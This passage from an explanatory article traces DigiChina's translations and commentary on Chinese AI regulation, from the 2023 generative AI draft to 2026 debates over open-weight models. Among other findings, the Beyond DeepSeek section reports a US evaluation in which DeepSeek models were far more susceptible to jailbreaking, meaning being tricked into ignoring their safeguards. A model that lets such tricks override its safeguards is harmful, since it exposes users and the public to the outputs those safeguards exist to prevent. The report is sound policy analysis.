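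Under the draft, a company offering such a service to the public in mainland China would have to:

- submit a security assessment to the CAC and register its algorithm before launch;
- ensure that the output reflected "Socialist Core Values" and was "true and accurate";
- take responsibility for everything the system generated, even when another business had built its product on the model through a programming interface (API);
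- use only lawfully obtained training data, with no content that infringed intellectual property, and ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity";
- require users to give their real identities, and not build profiles of them from what they typed;
- retrain the model or take similar steps within three months if it produced forbidden content, so that it would not do so again.

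If no existing law set a penalty and a company refused to correct a violation, regulators could fine it up to 100,000 yuan and suspend its service.

The four translators were Toner, Creemers, Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), and Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina. DigiChina listed them in random order, so it is unclear who did most of the work. Webster edited the text. During the editing, DigiChina consulted a version by China Law Translate, so a second English translation must have existed almost immediately. Comparing the two was an easy way to catch mistakes, because separate translators are unlikely to make the same ones. DigiChina did not say what it changed as a result.

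As in 2017, the translators put their additions in square brackets, for example to explain that "programmable interfaces" meant APIs. They translated the same Chinese term for the regulator, the CAC, as "state cyberspace and information department" in Article 6 but "state cybersecurity and informatization department" in Article 7. A reader with no Chinese might take these for two agencies, but DigiChina again printed the full Chinese text underneath, so those who could read it could check.

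### How specialists read the draft

All four translators also contributed to DigiChina's accompanying forum, *How Will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* One puzzle was why the CAC wanted new rules when its rules on "deep synthesis" (media that AI creates or alters) had taken effect only that January and covered almost the same technologies.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment answered that officials had written the earlier rules with faked video and audio in mind, not chatbots with tens of millions of users. He saw this as a weakness of regulating one application at a time, since each new use of AI can require another regulation. The European Union instead covers most uses of AI in one law, the AI Act. But Sheehan also thought the Chinese approach had helped the CAC act quickly, because it could reuse tools such as the filing system.

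The contributors disagreed more about what the rules would do to Chinese companies. Toner thought the training data requirements were so demanding and vague that developers would probably struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns and have no inherent grasp of truth, so a duty to produce only accurate content could be a heavy burden. Triolo pointed out that censors could not control chatbots by blocking keywords, so companies would have to build political limits into the models, and that answers would become dull if the limits were too strict.

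Creemers was less surprised and less worried by the draft. The CAC had issued similar rules for other online content since 2014, and Creemers expected the constraints to change the direction of Chinese AI more than its speed. The search company Baidu already had partnerships to put its chatbot into cars and household goods, where people do not usually ask about politics.

Chinese developers have since done much better than Toner's forecast would suggest. But the forecast was about a draft that regulators then changed, so the developers' success is not a fair test of it.

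Seven agencies, including the CAC, released the final rules on 13 July 2023, according to the law firm Cooley's *China Issues Measures On Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. DigiChina described the revisions as significant but does not seem to have translated the final text. The Australian National University's library holds China Law Translate's version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, uses the same translation in its entry of the same title.

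DigiChina had less reason to produce another English version because a good one was already available. But its own translation is of rules that never took effect in that form, and it does not seem to have published a list of changes like the one Webster wrote in 2022. Researchers who need the law as it took effect have to use another source.

### A proposed AI law

In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a model AI law. The State Council had recently announced that it would work towards an AI law, and the team meant its text as a reference for the drafters.

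DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a guest translation arranged by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety. Creemers contributed, but according to an editor's note, DigiChina did not edit the text for accuracy or house style. For example, the guest translators call the 2017 AI plan the "Next Generation" plan, a title DigiChina had dropped by 2018.

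Under the model law, a new National AI Office would draw up a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could develop or offer without a permit. Companies would only have to register everything else. The office would normally decide on complete permit applications within 45 days.

In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Webster called the model law's influence uncertain because such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation, but sometimes the process stalls. A team at the same academy had drafted a privacy law in 2005, and little of it survived in the law that took effect in 2021. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who had also helped edit the translation, saw the articles on human control and on large general-purpose models as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were starting to worry about similar risks.

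Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between regulators unless lawmakers also limited the existing agencies' powers. Zhou and Shi observed that the scholars had not explained what would go on the list, so it was hard to tell how strict the law would be. Qiheng Chen criticised the lack of separate treatment for open-source models, whose developers might be researchers unable to afford compliance.

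CSET, not DigiChina, translated *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a later proposal by another group of legal scholars, Zhang and Yang.

### Explanation and commentary in 2025

Both of DigiChina's newsletters in 2024 were about data rules. It returned to AI on 6 February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris, with *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* by Caroline Meinhardt and Webster. Meinhardt had been a student editor at DigiChina in 2022 and later managed policy research at Stanford HAI.

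Britain, the United States and other countries had set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and ten members had formed an international network without China. The new China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself as China's counterpart. Its website was only in English, had many broken links and named no director. From this and a little other evidence, Meinhardt and Webster concluded that it was a consortium of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, and probably not a government office. They also noted that its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development first and uses a word for safety that can equally mean security. They therefore cautioned against assuming that the group would share its foreign counterparts' priorities.

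In late April, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. In 2018 DigiChina had translated the official report of the only previous session on the subject, and CSET referred its readers to that version. CSET's Ben Murphy translated the report of the new session, and DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* relied on his translation.

Webster still added notes on disputed terms. One concerned a phrase that contributors Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou translated as "safe, reliable, and controllable". DigiChina had used "secure" instead of "safe" in 2018, and Webster wrote that the best English translation varied by context.

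Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi's reference to "unprecedented risks and challenges" was his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Wagner and Zhou agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, but thought Xi had mostly given more emphasis to existing policy. Toner was struck by how little had changed, as the report did not mention large language models. The published account named no specific dangers, so readers cannot tell from it which interpretation was right.

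DigiChina published its lexicon *How China talks about 'agentic AI'* on 17 October 2025. Some Chinese writers use terms built on *dàilǐ*, a representative acting for someone else, while others prefer *zhìnéngtǐ*, an "intelligent entity", which emphasises the system's independence more. One government think tank used both. The lexicon also surveys standards and reports on AI agents, most of them non-binding, and notes that existing rules apply to agents that recommend or generate content. DigiChina summarised these documents but translated none in full.

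### The brief on open-weight models

DigiChina published its most technical work on AI with Stanford HAI on 16 December 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) examines China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the trained parameters. Its five authors included Webster and two Stanford computer scientists, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning.

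The paper compares the designs, licences and published test results of four model families, chosen to show the range of Chinese developers. It uses existing data on adoption and performance.

| Family | Developer | Parameters in largest model | Parameters active at a time | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba Cloud | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
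| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |

All four developers used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters process each piece of text. This saves computing power, which Chinese companies are short of because of American limits on chip exports. The licences allow broad commercial use, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek had attached more restrictions to some of their 2024 models.

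Meinhardt and colleagues took most of their adoption figures from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. From August 2024 to August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and models from American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of the new modified models on the site that month were built on Chinese models.

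The lead in total downloads was therefore small, and about two-thirds of downloads were of models from neither country's developers. The figure for modified models is stronger evidence, since adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it. Neither figure measures everyday use, because no one can count the copies running on private machines. The authors called for better data on how organisations use the models.

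On performance, they cited Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model. They warned that developers can game such rankings. They also cited a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were 12 times as susceptible as comparable American ones to "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

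The authors thought the Chinese government had helped mainly by training engineers and creating favourable conditions, and that DeepSeek seemed to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. They also thought official support for open models might not last, because a serious accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict the models quickly.

### From translation to analysis

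DigiChina sent only two newsletters in 2024 and two in 2025, up to November. But newsletters are a poor measure of its output. The October lexicon, for example, was on its website but not in the newsletter's archive.

DigiChina's work on AI did not clearly shrink between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it published at least two translations, one by guests, and two forums. In 2025 it published at least an explanatory article, a forum, the lexicon and the joint brief. The type of work changed more than the amount, since none of the 2025 pieces was a full translation.

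DigiChina's small staff may be one reason. Another is that more organisations now do this work. CSET published a translation of draft rules on AI ethics reviews, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and began translating the final version after its release in April 2026. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt and colleagues, links to DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan but to CSET's translation of a recent policy on spreading AI through industry.

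In June 2026, the home page still had DigiChina's older description of itself, so the new wording does not help to date the change.

The forums continued in March and July 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China focused on measures to get more out of the computing hardware China already had. Murphy, who had translated Xi's 2025 remarks for CSET, also commented.

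DigiChina's July forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, was about Xi's 17 July speech in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, said the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" over AI specifically. She was not sure that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by the phrase, since Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for independence from foreign technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a modest but real shift, and suggested that Chinese leaders had begun to take the safety of the underlying models more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Schaefer expected stricter testing before release, although Xi had also repeated his support for open-source AI.

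### Webster on open weights, August 2026

A month later, Webster (2026) discussed the apparent conflict between those two messages in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. The byline included Webster's DigiChina title.

Webster disagreed with observers who took Xi's call to "encourage open source and openness" as a commitment to releasing model weights whatever the risks. He based this partly on the phrase's age, tracing it to the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have known that a recent paper by Google researchers would lead to large language models. At the time, the phrase referred to open-source development and to sharing technical advances across sectors. It now also includes open weights, but it still has the broader meaning.

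Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster connected this with a sentence in China's generative AI regulation directing the state to "maintain equal emphasis on development and security". The sentence is not in the April 2023 draft that DigiChina translated.

Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Drawing on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, he offered several hypotheses about why it had not stopped the releases:

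- Officials probably do not fear that dissidents will use open models to organise, because they already monitor the platforms on which people could reach a large audience.
- Cyberattacks could change their minds, but an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and Chinese systems were vulnerable before these models existed.
- Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might lead to new controls, but officials could require safeguards in training instead of banning open release.
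- Chinese open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first.

Companies might also close their models for commercial reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba had offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thought this was most likely a business decision, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top models.
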